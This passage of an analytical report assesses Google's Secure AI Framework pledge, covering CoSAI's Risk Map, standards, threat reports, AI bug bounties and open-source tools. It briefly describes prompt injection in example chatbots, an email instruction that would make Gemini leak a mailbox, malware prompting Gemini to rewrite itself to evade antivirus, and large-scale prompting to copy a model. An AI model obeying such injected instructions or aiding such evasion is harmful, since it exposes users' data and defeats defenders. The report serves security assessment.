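OASIS Open can turn a specification into a formal OASIS standard, but CoSAI labels the responsibility framework a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", and it and OASIS Open have presented the other publications as papers, frameworks or guidance. Companies can therefore follow CoSAI's advice but cannot yet claim to comply with a CoSAI standard. This distinction is less clear in the press releases. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) described CoSAI's mission as "establishing industry-wide AI security standards". CoSAI hosted a working session in September 2026 on a proposed standard for agents' identity and delegated authority, so a formal standard may eventually follow.

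### How Google's Risk Map became CoSAI's

Google contributed nothing from SAIF's catalogue in the coalition's first year. Kent Walker's *A summer of security* (2025) promised on 15 July that Google would donate SAIF data to help the workstreams on agents, cyber defence and supply chains. On 16 September, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced the donation, which included the CoSAI Risk Map (CoSAI-RM). Rao, the IBM co-chair, expected the donation to help the governance workstream most, although Walker had not mentioned that workstream. Governance was the workstream that still had to write a catalogue of risks and controls, and Google gave it an existing one.

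CoSAI has since changed the map in several ways.

A June 2026 copy of CoSAI's introduction to its map replaces Google's model creators and model consumers with seven roles. The responsibility framework, approved in May, lists eight: model providers, data providers, platform providers, those who run models for others, suppliers of agent platforms, application developers, governance staff and users. The finer division helps a firm with several suppliers, because "model consumer" could describe almost anyone who has not trained a model. But parts of the introduction still assign controls to creators or consumers.

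In October 2025, CoSAI replaced a single box for agents and plugins with separate components for an agent's reasoning core, tools, memory, and inputs and outputs.

CoSAI matches each of the eight roles to one in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms. CoSAI's repository also connects the map to other security frameworks.

The catalogue is available as structured text files, which a company can load into its compliance system or use to build automatic checks.

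CoSAI has archived Google's old self-assessment questionnaire and replaced it with an explorer where users identify their roles and see the relevant risks and controls. The explorer does not give a score.

Google still runs the questionnaire on its own website, so there are now two versions of the map. Google's version suits a small team that wants a quick start, while CoSAI's suits a company that has to divide the work among several suppliers or wants the data in its own tools.

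The map is the best evidence so far that an outside group has extended SAIF. CoSAI's *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* describes the map as underlying all four workstreams, and the responsibility framework uses the map's roles. The connection is looser in places. For example, the responsibility framework lists "Supply Chain Compromise" among SAIF's risks, but none of Google's 15 risks has that name.

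Google is also not the only donor. Cisco gave CoSAI its Project CodeGuard, for securing code that AI writes, in February 2026.

### Who has joined and left

CoSAI grew quickly at first. According to Adkins and Venables, it had 14 founders in July 2024 and 35 partners by October. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) put the number at 45 in June 2025. The number has stayed near 45 since. Meta joined on 3 February 2026 as a premier sponsor, the highest tier, and the health insurer Humana now has a premier seat too. Huawei and Lenovo have ordinary seats.

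The total has stayed steady despite a lot of turnover. Every sponsor has a seat on the board, so a company missing from the board has probably left. Twelve of the 14 founders remained in November 2026. Chainguard, which specialises in software supply chains, was missing from the list of founding sponsors that OASIS Open printed in September 2025. Wiz has also gone, perhaps because Google agreed to buy it in 2025. Palo Alto Networks joined as a premier sponsor in June 2025 and was off the premier list by the following February. Snyk and Zscaler were still on the list that February, but neither had a board seat in November. Six smaller companies that praised CoSAI on its first anniversary, including HiddenLayer and Lasso Security, are also missing.

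The large AI developers have stayed, and their membership matters most for CoSAI's authority. But several of the missing companies sell security products, and CoSAI needs such companies to build its advice into their products.

### Whether CoSAI has reduced fragmentation

The founders complained in the charter that developers faced a "patchwork of guidelines and standards". Two years later, in May 2026, the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* still described a "confusing mix of frameworks and recommendations that often conflict". MOSAIC is a joint effort to align such guidance, beginning with common definitions. Its charter members include CoSAI, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and two OWASP projects. It is a good sign that CoSAI was willing to join, but its own work had evidently not solved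 the problem.

In July 2026 NVIDIA, a founder of CoSAI, launched a second industry forum, the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* names seven other CoSAI founders among the first partners: Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Wiz. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and Muncaster (2026) highlighted the gaps in the headline *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It is now a Linux Foundation project.

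Unlike CoSAI, the alliance advocates for open models. NVIDIA argues that defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own machines, and asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. Closed AI tools blocked the forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 actions. NVIDIA acknowledges that attackers can misuse open models too. The three absent companies all sell access to closed models, which may explain why they did not join.

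The two groups could complement each other, since the alliance mainly builds tools and CoSAI mostly writes guidance. But both cover agents' identities, permissions and logs, and the SAFE guidelines give security teams another document to reconcile. Eight of CoSAI's founders evidently wanted something CoSAI did not provide.

CoSAI has had more success with other organisations that write guidance. By July 2026, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, had joined its technical committee. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance publish their own AI security advice, so they can now spot contradictions while CoSAI is still drafting. Their power is limited because the whole technical committee has only one vote on the board that approves the final text.

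## What Google did about standards, governments, threat reports, bug bounties and tools

The first step of Google's pledge covered partners and standards. Google brought in the promised partners through CoSAI. Some of the standards were already finished when it made the pledge.

### Which standards were still open

NIST released its AI RMF on 26 January 2023, more than four months before SAIF, so Google could still influence the guidance that NIST built around the framework, but not the original text. ISO/IEC 42001 was still in preparation when Google made its pledge. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) gives the standard's publication date as 18 December 2023, six months after the pledge, but the main arguments over an international standard are usually settled by six months before publication. Of the two older security standards, ISO had already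 issued a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2022. NIST was still revising its Cybersecurity Framework and finished version 2.0 in February 2024, so Google had the most opportunity to influence that one.

Google says it took part in work on standards. In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey describe a Google team that "continuously collaborates" with NIST and ISO, but they don't name a committee or any clause that Google helped write. On its safety website, Google says only that its work with policymakers and bodies such as NIST contributes to evolving regulatory frameworks.

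The evidence is better that Google contributed to a document it had not mentioned in its pledge. In November 2023 the US and British cybersecurity agencies published joint guidelines for developing AI systems securely. CISA (2023), the American agency, reported that 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed them. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Google among the contributors, along with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others.

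Through the joint guidelines, some of Google's advice may also have reached the British government's later voluntary code of practice for AI security, which was intended as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the joint guidelines among its main references, along with MITRE ATLAS, three OWASP projects and Singapore's guidelines. It does not list SAIF, but the list is not exhaustive, so the omission shows only that SAIF was not an obvious choice.

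NIST has since started applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, which is close to what Google said it would help with. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a preliminary draft published after a public workshop and three working sessions. Its authors, all from NIST and MITRE, thank the participants without naming them. The draft divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. *SAIF in the real world*, a Google guide by Chuvakin and Stone, uses the same three categories. The division is obvious enough that two groups could easily have reached it separately, so the overlap doesn't show that Google influenced NIST.

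NIST is at least willing to cite a company's framework. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a framework by the data company Databricks among the draft's references. NIST offers these references as optional aids for achieving an outcome, so a citation would not make a company's framework a standard.

### Complying with a standard and agreeing with one

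The evidence that Google complies with standards is much clearer than the evidence that it shaped them. In late 2023 Google had Coalfire, a security assessor, examine Vertex AI, its platform for building AI products. Manfra and Godfrey published the favourable result and quoted the assessor as saying that Google's AI principles "date back more than a decade". Google published those principles in 2018, so the quote overstates their age.

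Formal certification is stronger evidence. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate exactly a year after the standard came out. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, certification now covers Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Google acknowledges on the same page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Customers can therefore conclude that Google has an organised process for managing AI risks, but not that it applies all 24 SAIF controls.

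Google also says that SAIF is consistent with others' standards, which is a weaker claim. It suggests that using SAIF could help an organisation meet "forthcoming standards", and gives the NIST AI RMF as an example, although NIST had finished it before SAIF appeared. Chuvakin and Stone call SAIF an "umbrella framework" whose elements can be mapped to the joint guidelines, but most security frameworks overlap enough to be mapped this way.

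Google did act on its pledge to support standards, mainly through the joint guidelines. However, this evidence doesn't link any passage in a finished standard to Google, so the results of its work and their adoption by others remain unproven.

### Customers and governments

In 2024 Google said on its safety website that it was hosting SAIF workshops. A later version of the page omits the workshops and has CoSAI in their place. Google Cloud also sells a consulting service in which its specialists teach customers to implement SAIF, and simulated attacks for training security staff. Public bodies can book a free session with an expert who knows SAIF. Google Cloud describes the session as an "initial, high-level conversation", not a full audit.

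Google's published guidance is easier to judge, and some of it is good. Chuvakin and Stone follow a model through six stages, from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished system, and explain which SAIF elements matter at each. At the first stage, for instance, they say a team should ask whether it has permission to use the data, whether the public will use the system and who will host it.

They also show how the same attack becomes more serious in a different setting, using three invented chatbots:

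- An internal assistant answers new employees' questions about company procedures. Prompt injection is possible, but outsiders cannot reach the assistant.
- A public chatbot has the same weakness, and anyone on the internet can try to exploit it.
- A customer-service agent can cancel orders and make replacement purchases, so a successful injection has consequences outside the conversation.

This is a useful supplement to the self-assessment, which does not rank risks.

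Google's best-known government partnership in this area was its work with DARPA, the US defence research agency, on the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Walker explains that competitors built AI tools to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The contest has little to do with SAIF, because it used AI to protect ordinary software, whereas most of SAIF is about protecting AI. In January 2026, Curry and Chuvakin reported Google Cloud's decision to join Auto-ISAC, a cybersecurity group for the car industry. This is also general security work.

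The workshops and guides are enough for this step to pass on act and output. Customers asked for more detailed instructions on SAIF, which hints at uptake, because people seldom ask for those unless they are trying to use something. Curry and Chuvakin's forum post announcing the resulting paper has more than 2,000 views but no replies, so it is hard to know what those customers did next.

### Threat reports

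Google's threat intelligence teams have reported regularly on how attackers use AI. In January 2025 they described how state-backed hackers had used Gemini, and said Iranian groups used it most. The hackers mostly wanted help with research, code, translation and phishing messages. Google found that Gemini helped them work faster but didn't give them new kinds of attack.

By November 2025, Google was describing malicious programs that query a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google considered it experimental. Russian military hackers were already using another, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It got its commands from an open model.

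These reports name groups and techniques, which gives other defenders something to look for. They don't measure how common AI is in cybercrime, because Google can see what a hacker asks Gemini but not what they ask a competitor's chatbot or a model on a private computer. A country may rank high in Google's data because its hackers prefer Gemini.

The reports mostly cover attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, which the pledge's loose wording allowed. The main exception was a February 2026 report of attempts to copy Gemini's abilities by prompting it on a large scale, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. On the Risk Map, this is model reverse engineering, which is close to the model theft Google warned about in 2023. A company that sells access to its own model could use this report to decide what traffic to watch for.

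Walker gives a different example of threat intelligence. Google's analysts had signs that attackers knew of a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, then found the flaw, and Google says it stopped the attackers before they could exploit it. This helped SQLite's users, but defenders learned little from it about protecting AI models.

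Google acted on its pledge in these areas and produced work as a result. Other researchers have made some use of that work. Cisco's security team, in its own framework, cites a 2025 Google report on how attackers use AI tools.

### Bug bounties

Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI in October 2023, less than five months after the pledge. The rules covered all four attacks SAIF was meant to prevent: prompt injection, extraction of training data, hidden manipulation of a model and model theft. Google also listed findings it would not pay for, such as extracting public information from a model, though extracting a private record could qualify.

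Kotsovinos and Flynn reported in October 2025 that Google had paid more than $430,000 in bounties for AI-related issues, but they didn't say how many flaws or researchers this covered. The total is small compared with the roughly $12 million that Google paid in bounties for all kinds of flaws in 2024 alone. This may be because AI flaws were rare, hard to find or poorly rewarded.

Google launched a separate AI programme that month. It put the rules and rewards in one place and took over AI issues from a programme covering abuse of Google's products. This should help researchers, who no longer have to work out which rules apply to a finding.

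The new programme excludes content problems. If someone gets Gemini to write something offensive, Google wants them to report it through the product's feedback button, and doesn't pay for the report. Kotsovinos and Flynn say the button records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. By contrast, a hidden instruction in an email that made Gemini leak the rest of the mailbox would be a security flaw.

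The distinction is sensible, because engineers can't usually fix a bad answer with a single patch. But Google pledged to reward research on "AI safety and security", and it has kept the security part of that promise better than the safety part. A researcher who spends weeks finding a reliable way round Gemini's content rules now has no financial reason to report it.

Even so, bug bounties are the clearest success of the five steps. Google expanded the programme, published its rules and paid outsiders who reported bugs under them. The White House commitments may be partly responsible.

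### Open-source tools

Google didn't publish a list of the tools that fulfilled its promise of "several open source tools", so the table includes the main candidates.

| Tool | Date | What it does | SAIF element |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fuzzing code | January 2024 | Uses a language model to write tests that feed software strange inputs until it breaks | 3 |
| Magika | February 2024 | Identifies file types, which helps security software catch disguised malware | 3 |
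| Model signing library | April 2025 (version 1.0) | Lets developers sign models and users check the signatures | 1 |
| Timesketch extension | Announced July 2025 | Uses AI to carry out the first stage of an investigation after a break-in | 2 and 3 |
| AuraInspector | January 2026 | Finds mistaken access settings in a Salesforce product | None specifically |

The signing library fits the promise best. Google developed it with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation, which also hosts SLSA. The library calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each file in a model and signs the complete list. A user's computer then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. Developers can sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an ordinary login and records it in a public log, so they don't have to guard a secret key for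 years. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue this way, which is good evidence of uptake.

The library took 22 months to reach version 1.0, which does not fit "soon" well, although Google had begun the work publicly in October 2023. The two tools from early 2024 arrived faster, but they use AI to defend ordinary software and count towards the pledge only because element 3 of SAIF is about automating defences. Timesketch existed before SAIF, and its new features run on Sec-Gemini, one of Google's own models, so the open code relies on a Google service for them. AuraInspector is useful but unrelated to SAIF.

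Google published several tools, counted broadly, but only the signing library protects an AI system directly. That makes it the best starting point for a team that wants to build on Google's open-source work. The others are better treated as additions to the team's normal security tools.

### Who uses SAIF

There appears to be no public register of organisations that have adopted SAIF. Google does not collect answers to the self-assessment, which protects users' privacy but leaves Google without the most obvious source of adoption figures. *SAIF in the real world* illustrates its advice with companies called X, Y and Z, so it does not identify adopters either.

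Surveys offer an indirect measure of SAIF's adoption. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 61% of 113 chief information security officers were aligning their organisations with the NIST AI RMF. That summary gives no figure for SAIF. Some respondents may still have used it, since an organisation can follow both frameworks, but NIST's is evidently the one that security chiefs are asked about.

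The survey also shows how far practice lags behind the advice, whichever framework an organisation prefers:

| Practice | Organisations doing it | Related SAIF element |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a register of approved AI tools | 60% | 6 |
| Logging and monitoring prompts | 31% | 2 |
| Detecting and defending against prompt injection | 19% | 2 |
| Red teaming and adversarial testing specific to AI | 16% | 5 |
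| Filtering outputs or using guardrails | 15% | 2 |

This pattern fits the earlier division between ordinary security and newer work. Most organisations have managed the inventory, which resembles what they already do for other software. Few have managed the AI-specific practices, and 37% told IANS that adversarial testing was not currently a priority. If many organisations had adopted SAIF in full, the adoption figures for these practices should be higher.

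The most prominent recommendation of SAIF comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, whose blog post *AI Security Governance* (2025) advises organisations to adopt an established framework, such as SAIF or the alliance's own AI Controls Matrix. The advice comes from a survey report that Google commissioned, a fact the alliance states elsewhere but not in the post. The advice may still be sound, but it can't count as independent support, and the post gives no figure for how many respondents use SAIF.

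Cisco researchers Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, which discusses SAIF alongside the safety guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They credit such guidelines with drawing on practical experience of running AI at scale, but complain that companies often tailor them to their own products, keep much of the method private and say too little about systems in which several agents work together.

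Some of this criticism is fair to SAIF, whose detailed instructions do lean on Google's products. But it is aimed at four companies, and the SAIF page that Chang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, although they published two months after SAIF 2.0 added a map for agents. They also rated their own framework as fully covering all seven dimensions in their comparison and the industry guidelines as fully covering none, which is predictable when a company chooses the dimensions itself.

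Cisco evidently did not think SAIF was enough for its customers, and its decision to write its own framework probably shows this better than its criticisms do. Cisco is a close partner of Google's that helped found CoSAI and co-chairs its board, yet it produced a separate catalogue of 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques. The two frameworks can be used together, since Cisco's classifies attacks in much finer detail and SAIF is better at assigning controls to people.

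Smaller signs suggest that practitioners know about SAIF. Packt's *Secure AI framework (SAIF)*, a section of a book for practitioners, teaches the six elements. CoSAI's Risk Map repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had 92 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 35 forks (copies that someone can modify) in July 2026. Those numbers are modest for a project with dozens of corporate sponsors, though a company can download the files without starring or forking the repository. CoSAI's extension of the map is stronger evidence of uptake than any of these.

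### What outside assessors have tested

Outsiders have assessed Google's security commitments, but not SAIF itself. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, which overlap with SAIF in areas such as bug bounties and protecting model weights. The 16 companies averaged 17% on protecting weights, and 11 of them scored zero. A low score could reflect secrecy as well as weak security. These industry-wide figures are also little evidence of how Google in particular performed.

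The ISO certificate and Coalfire's assessment concern how Google manages AI risks internally. Neither shows whether organisations that follow SAIF suffer fewer successful attacks, which prospective users would most want to know. A researcher could test this by attacking similar systems with and without the recommended controls, much as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did on a small scale with their email chatbot.
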